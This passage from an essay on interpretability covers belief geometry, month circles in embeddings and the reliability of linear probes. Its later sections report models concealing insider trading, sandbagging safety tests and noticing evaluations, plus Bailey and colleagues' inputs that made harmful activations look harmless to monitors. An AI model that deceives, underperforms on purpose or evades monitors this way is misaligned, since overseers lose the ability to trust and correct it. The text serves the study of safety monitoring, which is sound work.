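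The prediction is impressive because the theory it came from was developed to study prediction in general, not transformers. But the theory only shows that a recurrent network needs the full probabilities, because it has to carry all its information about earlier symbols in its internal state. A transformer can access the earlier symbols directly, so for transformers the claim was only a reasonable hypothesis. The theory also doesn't explain why the encoding is linear. Rick Goldstein chose weights by hand for a transformer that solves the second process perfectly, and its activations don't encode the probabilities linearly. So the task explains why the information is useful, but something about training must explain why it is encoded linearly.

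The evidence also came from a linear probe, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether the networks use the encoded probabilities to update their predictions. The processes they studied had only three to five hidden states. Later work found the same geometry in recurrent networks, and *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention, which moves information between positions in a transformer, as the mechanism that builds this geometry.

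It is much less clear whether models trained on ordinary text develop such shapes. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Google's Gemma-2-9B and found 13 groups of features that might form one. Some could be artefacts, where the features happen to span a triangle but the position inside it predicts nothing extra. The evidence from prediction and intervention agreed in only one case.

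### Why the months lie on a circle

Researchers have found that in the representations of models trained on ordinary text, the months lie on a circle, historical years lie along a curve, and a linear probe can recover a city's position. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived all three findings from how often words occur near each other.

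They started with word embeddings, an older kind of language model that learns one vector per word and uses no other information. For words $i$ and $j$ that occur near each other with probability $P_{ij}$, and separately with probabilities $P_i$ and $P_j$, training makes the product of their vectors approximate

$$M_{ij}\approx\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j},$$

which is positive when the words occur together more often than chance. The main assumption is a symmetry. For any two months, $M_{ij}$ depends only on how far apart they are in the year, so January and March have the same value as June and August. The components of the vectors must then be waves that repeat over the year.

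The four seasons show why. Suppose $M_{ij}$ is 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones. These numbers are invented, but similar ones would give the same pattern. Apart from a component that all four seasons share, the strongest two components of the matrix are $(1,0,-1,0)$ and $(0,1,0,-1)$, each with weight 0.9. Using them as coordinates puts spring at $(1,0)$, summer at $(0,1)$, autumn at $(-1,0)$ and winter at $(0,-1)$, so the seasons lie on a circle in calendar order. The remaining component, $(1,-1,1,-1)$, alternates faster and has weight 0.3. The symmetry produces the waves, and the slowest wave is the strongest because neighbouring seasons occur together more often than opposite ones.

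Years don't wrap around, so their waves form an open curve. The slowest wave rises steadily from the earliest year to the latest, so a linear probe can recover the date from it. Faster waves add precision. Karkada and colleagues derived a limit on the probe's squared error that falls as $1/r$ for years and $1/\sqrt r$ for places on a map, where $r$ is the number of components the probe uses. This also fits the earlier finding that a Pythia model's word embeddings already contain much of the information about places' locations.

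The team tested the theory on embeddings trained on 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia and on the activations of Gemma 2 2B. The predicted shapes agreed well with both, with a few exceptions. In the Wikipedia embeddings, the curve for years has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles cover them that the symmetry breaks down. The month "May" is out of place because it is also a verb, but in Gemma this problem goes away once the context makes the meaning clear.

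Then they removed the information about which months occur near each other by setting each pair to the value expected by chance. The circle survived, in the right order. Words like "ski" and "beach" also vary with the season, so they still carry information about which months are close together. Ten highly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, whereas the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. How the months occur together is therefore too narrow an explanation for the circle. The time of year affects a large part of the vocabulary, so removing 144 entries from the table makes little difference to the pattern.

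*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the result to other kinds of symmetry. For example, it derives the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory, from the symmetry between major and minor chords. The derivation uses group theory, as the margin theorem did for reordering objects. Other shapes remain unexplained, including those that models use for hierarchies, such as animals and their species. The proofs also cover only word embeddings, so the agreement with Gemma is evidence that the theory applies to language models, but not a proof that it does.

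### Networks trained separately

If training explains a structure, networks with similar training should share it. Simon and colleagues review many reports of this. Networks with different random starting weights, designs and even types of data often develop similar activations, and the similarity tends to grow as models improve. Image generators with different designs produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. However, a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues found that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

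Two networks can have similar activations without following the same algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) introduces a test for whether two networks follow the same algorithm that doesn't require knowing what the algorithm is. Sun and Toneva alter each network in ways that shouldn't affect its algorithm, for example by changing components that play no part in the task. If the two networks follow the same algorithm, each network's activations should be no closer to those of its own altered versions than to those of the other network's altered versions. The score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the networks can't be distinguished by their activations.

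They checked the test on networks built to decide whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01.

Sun and Toneva then compared language models on indirect object identification, the task of naming who received something. Models within the same family agreed closely, with average scores of 0.73 for Pythia and 0.92 for GPT-2, but the average between the two families was 0.13. These results agree with earlier studies that traced the circuits by hand.

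Both families can do the task, so its demands can't explain why the Pythia models agree with each other and differ from GPT-2. The cause must be something that differs between the families, but their training texts, designs and training procedures all differ, so the comparison doesn't show which of these matters. Finding out would require training new models that differ in only one respect. This is easy in modular addition, where the theory already predicts which features should agree. Every maximum-margin network uses all the frequencies, but which units handle which frequencies will differ between two networks with different random starts.

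### What a structure is for

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), the philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that a system's origin helps determine what its internal states represent. On his account, producing an outcome is one of a system's tasks if the system does it reliably in varied conditions and not by accident. It is no accident if natural selection or learning stabilised the behaviour because of its results, if the behaviour helped the system persist, or if a designer intended it. An internal state represents what it correlates or corresponds with in the world if the system's use of that relation explains how the system performs the task.

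Shea's examples include place cells in rats. Each cell fires when the rat is in a particular location in a maze. Cells for neighbouring places tend to activate each other, so the links between cells correspond to the maze's layout. A resting rat can activate a sequence of these cells before choosing a route. The correspondence counts as representation because the rat uses it to get to food, and learning reinforces routes that succeed.

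The account gives a reason to ignore most of the correspondences that Newman's argument produces. The coins correspond to the family, for example, but nothing uses that correspondence. The account is also consistent with the verdict on the toy network, where a probe could read off a property that the network did not use.

Shea's account links a match in a trained network to the network's success. Training kept the cosine waves because they helped produce right answers, and they helped because the angles corresponded to the numbers. The correspondence therefore partly explains why the network has the states it has, and a record of successful swaps does not contain that explanation.

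The circle of months is a harder case. It would be useful for working out what month comes five months after November, but it also appears in word embeddings, which never do such sums. It may therefore be a by-product of learning which words go together. In *The Spandrels of San Marco* (1979), Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin warned biologists against assuming that a feature exists for the purpose it serves. Any dome on arches has tapering spaces between the arches, but these suit their mosaics so well that a visitor might think the building was designed around them. A language model could put the circle to use even if it is a by-product, but it may not. A 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues reports that the language model Llama reasons about months and other cycles with ordinary base-10 addition. On Shea's account, the circle would represent the order of the months only in a model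 that uses that order in a task.

### Does the history matter?

Suppose someone picks weights at random and happens to get exactly the weights of a network trained on modular addition. The two networks give the same answers and respond in the same way to every swap. The random one has no training history, so training history can't be part of how either network works. This is a version of the Swampman case from Donald Davidson's *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance forms a perfect double of a man.

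The objection is correct about mechanism, because once we know the weights, the history adds nothing to an explanation of how the network gets from an input to an answer. The objection is also a problem for Shea. On his account, the states of the lucky network represent nothing at first, although they do everything that the trained network's states do. Shea accepts this about newly formed doubles, and holds that they would acquire representations once learning or survival began to stabilise what they do. Someone who cares only about mechanism will find this result odd. We can avoid it by letting a state's present use determine what it represents, but then the account no longer explains why the system has such a useful state.

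Despite this objection, the training history explains why the trained network's weights are cosine waves, while nothing explains why the lucky network's are. The same explanation applies to networks that nobody has examined yet, which is how Shai and colleagues knew which fractal to look for.

An interventionist, who explains things by what makes a difference to them, should accept this answer as an explanation. Training data affects the finished network, and researchers can change the data to find out how. One such experiment removed the months' direct connections and corrected a plausible story about where the circle came from. Geiger and colleagues' view that a tested algorithm leaves nothing more to demand was limited to one behaviour of one system at one time. The history of the weights is irrelevant within that limit, but the question of why separately trained networks have the same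 structure falls outside it.

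## Can a match be relied on without knowing why it holds?

The formula for the toy network that compares two pairs of inputs showed where its match with the three-step algorithm fails. The network gives the wrong answer when the two inputs in each pair differ and one pair's difference is more than 199 times the other's. On the input $(1, 0, 1000, 0)$, for example, it outputs 8.01 instead of 0.

How often this happens depends on how the inputs are distributed. If all four are random numbers between 0 and 1, the two numbers in a pair differ by 1/3 on average, and the chance that the other pair's difference is less than 1/199 of that is about 1 in 300. Either pair may have the smaller difference, so the network is wrong on about 1 input in 150. A researcher who tried a hundred such inputs would have a roughly even chance of seeing no error. But if someone records the second pair in millimetres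 instead of metres, so that its numbers run from 0 to 1,000, the same network gets about 87% of its answers wrong.

The weights also show whether a small adjustment would help. *Causal Abstraction* describes a larger version of this network in which the weight 0.99 becomes $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is small. With the same change, the toy network handles differences whose ratio is at most $(2-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.001 raises this limit from 199 to 1,999, but it also makes the output ten times smaller when exactly one pair differs. At $\varepsilon=0$ the network answers 1 for every input. So no choice of $\varepsilon$ makes the match hold for all numbers, and testing could not have proved this.

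This only works because the network is tiny. *Causal Abstraction* also discusses a network trained on the same task, whose weights give no insight into whether it follows the algorithm. And a tester who thinks of mixing metres and millimetres will find the toy network's error at once, without looking at the weights.

### Probes on unfamiliar data

Probes for truth provide a similar case in language models. Several early ones separated true statements from false ones well but did badly on sentences containing "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, traced this to the way the models encode truth. Let $v$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $s$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Apart from a part that depends on the topic, the activations are roughly

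$$v\,g+v\,s\,r,$$

where $g$ and $r$ are two directions. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction $g+r$. On a negated statement its score is

$$v\,(g-r)\cdot(g+r)=v\left(\lVert g\rVert^2-\lVert r\rVert^2\right),$$

which is near zero if the two directions are equally strong and has the wrong sign if $r$ is stronger. Training on both kinds of statement lets a researcher separate $g$ from $r$. The classifier that the three built in this way told true factual statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. They did not need to know how a model works out whether a statement is true, but they did need to know what else the old direction was tracking.

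Deception is harder to study because researchers need examples they know are deceptive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained probes on simple cases, such as a model following instructions to be honest or dishonest. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases, in which Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe detected 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses.

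These are good results on data unlike the training data, but the researchers still considered the probes too weak to be a robust defence. One reason for caution is that deceptive responses may be rare. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, a million responses contain 100 deceptive ones. The probe would catch at least 95 of them but also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be genuine.

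A test on new data is also informative only to the extent that the new data differ from the old. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe meant to detect lies in a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using twelve facts each from geography, science and history. The probe was trained on one subject and tested on the other two. But every lie came from a prompt that invited the model to play a fiction game, while every honest answer came from a short, direct question. A probe that detected the invitation rather than deception would do well in all three subjects. *Rift* acknowledges this and proposes a stricter test that varies the form of the deception.

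Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested how the style of a text affects deception probes on Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 1 to 27 billion parameters. After standard training, the probes were fragile and seemed to get worse as the models grew. After training on varied styles, probes on the 4-billion and 27-billion models reached an average AUROC of about 0.98 on styles they had not seen. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused both the fragility and the apparent effect of size. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use probes without a theory of deception, because more varied data may be enough. However, a new style of text is a much smaller change than a model that deceives for reasons of its own, and nobody has a collection of such cases to train on.

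### A monitor for Gemini

Google DeepMind already uses probes to watch for misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the development of probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are attractive mainly because they are cheap. Checking every request with a second language model could double the expense of running the first, whereas a probe uses activations the first model computes anyway. The best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

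The probes' worst problem was long prompts. The team avoided training on them because doing so cost over ten times as much, and probes trained on short prompts did not carry over. For the simplest probe we can see why. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or word fragments, and this probe averages a score over all $n$ of them:

$$f=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}w\cdot x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the activation at token $j$ and $w$ the direction the probe has learned. Suppose that each token of a harmful request scores 3 and each ordinary token −0.1. A harmful request of 20 tokens scores 3 on its own, but inside a harmless document of 10,000 tokens in total the average is about −0.09, and the probe misses it. Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, had the opposite fault and raised too many false alarms on long prompts.

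Kramár and colleagues improved the probe by taking the highest score instead of an average over the whole text. One version uses the score of the highest-scoring token, and another uses the highest weighted average over any ten tokens in a row. In the example above, both would give 3. They found this remedy by understanding how the probe adds up its scores, without needing to discover how Gemini recognises a cyberattack.

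They also trained many probes from different random starting points and kept those that did best on validation data. They then used the probe in a cascade, which treats a request as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and as an attack if it is above an upper one. When the score falls in between, the probe is unsure, and the request goes to a language model. Sending 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide.

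The team tested the probes on data that differed from the training data, including long prompts, existing jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) and automatically generated attacks. Changing the probe's design let it handle long prompts, but generalising broadly also required varied training data. Jailbreaks and conversations with several turns remained difficult, and the new methods did not much reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

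An unexplained match is particularly vulnerable to adaptive attacks, because an attacker can look for inputs on which it breaks. In 2024, Bailey and colleagues searched for inputs that would make a model produce harmful text while its activations looked harmless. The monitors they tested caught almost none of the harmful outputs, though the attacks still made the model produce harmful text more than 90% of the time. When the researchers retrained a monitor on the disguised activations, a new search defeated it again, and this continued for over 70 rounds. The search required access to the model's internals, which people using a commercial model over the internet normally don't have. But the result shows that a model can produce the same behaviour with very different activations, so a direction that tracks harmful behaviour in ordinary use need not be essential to it.

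### Features with readable names

If understanding a match makes it more reliable, probes built from intelligible parts should do better on new data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), using sparse autoencoder features, which come with descriptions in words. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on the front page, trained probes on Gemma-2-9B, and repeated part of the study on Llama-3.1-8B. The baselines were five standard methods applied to the raw activations, from logistic regression (a linear probe) to small neural networks.

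The team tested whether adding sparse-autoencoder probes to a researcher's existing methods would help. They chose the method for each task using validation data, because picking the best result on the test data would have favoured whichever set of methods had more kinds of probe. They selected sparse-autoencoder probes for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on the test data fell slightly. The probes also did not help on average when the training data was scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled.

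On eight tasks, the test data differed in kind from the training data, for example by being in another language or by replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The readable features often did worse than logistic regression on these tasks. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64. They had the phrase translated into fifteen languages and found that the feature responded most strongly to English and not at all to French.

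Other single features also scored well, for reasons that the scores do not reveal.

| Task | AUC | What the feature responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Is this place in Italy? | 0.989 | Italian things, though its automatic description is "names of researchers and scientific authors" |
| Did an AI write this text? | 0.82 | Mainly full stops and other punctuation |
| Did this headline appear while Obama was president? | 0.782 | Strings of numbers |

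The AI-written texts in the data usually ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. A probe that relied on this difference would fail if someone deleted the last character. Kantamneni and colleagues found the flaw by looking at a sparse-autoencoder feature, but an ordinary linear probe pointed to it too. When run over 2.8 million tokens of other text, the probe responded most to punctuation.

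So readable features did not make the probes more reliable. Earlier claims for them had relied partly on weak baselines. The features beat the baseline on 19.6% of 60 tasks when they could draw on the whole prompt and the baseline could use only its last token. With a better baseline, this fell to 8.7%. The study doesn't settle whether understanding helps in general, since a label such as "mentions of living rooms" explains very little about a feature. But even these labels helped the team find out why a probe failed and which match was an accident of the data.

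### The case for using what works

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, argues for judging interpretability work by its usefulness. The team had moved away from its earlier hope of reverse-engineering whole networks. They propose that researchers choose a problem that matters for safety, find a task that stands in for it, try the simplest method first and measure whether it works. Without such a task, they argue, researchers can easily mistake an attractive story about a network for knowledge of it.

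One of their examples comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model often said that it seemed to be being tested, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on different prompts to find directions related to this awareness, then suppressed those directions. This sometimes made the model behave worse, so the researchers learned something about its safety without tracing how it recognises a test.

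In this approach, which Barez and colleagues call pragmatic interpretability, researchers treat understanding as a means and expect evidence that it helps. The weak point is the substitute task, because success at finding lies told on instruction is little evidence that a method will find lies nobody asked for.

Aspirin is a familiar precedent from medicine. Bayer began selling it in 1899, but nobody knew how it relieved pain until 1971, when John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain, fever and inflammation. Doctors had been right to prescribe it before then, because they had seen what it did for many patients. Some had begun to use it against heart attacks after one doctor noticed that it made his patients bleed more easily.

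Vane's discovery was still valuable. Prostaglandins also protect the stomach lining, which explained why aspirin damages it. Later researchers found that the body makes the protective prostaglandins and the ones that cause inflammation largely with different enzymes, so companies designed drugs to block one enzyme and spare the other. One of these drugs, Vioxx, was gentler on the stomach, but it took a trial to show that people taking it had about twice as many heart attacks and strokes. Its maker withdrew it in 2004.

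Around 1980, researchers linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness in children recovering from influenza or chickenpox. They had not found the link earlier, despite eighty years of aspirin use and nine years of knowing the drug's mechanism.

The comparison with aspirin makes probes look more reliable than they are, for two reasons. Human bodies change very little from one generation to the next, but a developer may replace a model within months and have to fit a new probe, which lacks the old one's record of success. Probes used as monitors also face attackers who look for ways to evade them, and aspirin does not.

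### Situations nobody has tested

The case against relying on unexplained matches is strongest for claims about safety in new situations. A developer may want to know that a model will not help with an attack phrased in a new way, or that it has no hidden trigger. Tests alone support such claims only weakly. If a monitor makes no mistakes on $n$ independent cases, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about $3/n$. After 3,000 clean cases, the rate could still be one in a thousand, or a thousand errors in a million requests. Even this limit applies only to requests of the same kind as those tested. The toy network made no errors on its sixteen original inputs, but switching one pair to millimetres made it wrong most of the time.

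Barez and colleagues warn that ordinary safety training and adversarial testing may miss deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing other aims. A probe for deception reads activations instead of behaviour, but researchers still have to train and check it on cases they can label. Its score on known kinds of deception is weak evidence that it would detect a dangerous kind they have never caught. The detector for sleeper agents has the same limitation, since the researchers who tested it had planted the trigger themselves. Relying on such scores would repeat the mistake astronomers made when they trusted the Titius–Bode rule after it had fitted two new bodies.

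Geiger and colleagues suggest that a match is likely to carry over to new kinds of input if the states a researcher has picked out are native to the way the network works, because the network should then use them for those inputs too. Otherwise the match is unlikely to carry over, however well it fitted the old inputs. This is a good reason to want an explanation, though a researcher still has to find out which states are native.

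The pragmatist replies that explanations of large models face the same difficulty. Researchers obtain them from tested inputs, and they are incomplete even for those. A pathway that becomes active only after a hidden trigger will seem to do nothing in any experiment without the trigger, so an otherwise accurate account of the network may leave it out. In the toy network, we could trace exactly how the second layer turns 0s and 1s into answers, and that account was correct and complete for those inputs. But it didn't reveal the trouble with 1 and 1,000. We found that only once we had a formula covering every input, which nobody has for a language model.

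This reply is right about proofs, but partial explanations are more useful than it suggests. A researcher who knows that a probe has mixed truth with affirmation has reason to test it on sentences with "not". If a probe averages over a whole prompt, the researcher can try hiding a short request in a long document. If a feature responds to an English phrase, it should be tried in French. None of these explanations guarantees anything about untested inputs, but each makes some of them much more worth testing than others.

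The pragmatists have the better case when a probe is used to filter requests on a large scale. A developer can keep measuring its errors on real traffic, send doubtful cases to a more expensive check and retrain the probe when it starts to fail. Waiting for an explanation would mean going without a cheap safeguard that already works. Their case is weaker when a developer wants to use an old probe on a new model, in another language or against people trying to defeat it. Past scores are then a less reliable guide to how the probe will perform, and a partial explanation can show where it is likely to fail.

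The critics are right that a match cannot support the claim that a large model will *never* do something, however many tests the match has passed. An explanation that covered every possible input could support it, and a way to estimate rare failures from the weights might, but neither exists yet for a large model. Until one does, a developer has no good grounds for making the claim and should plan for the monitor to miss something.
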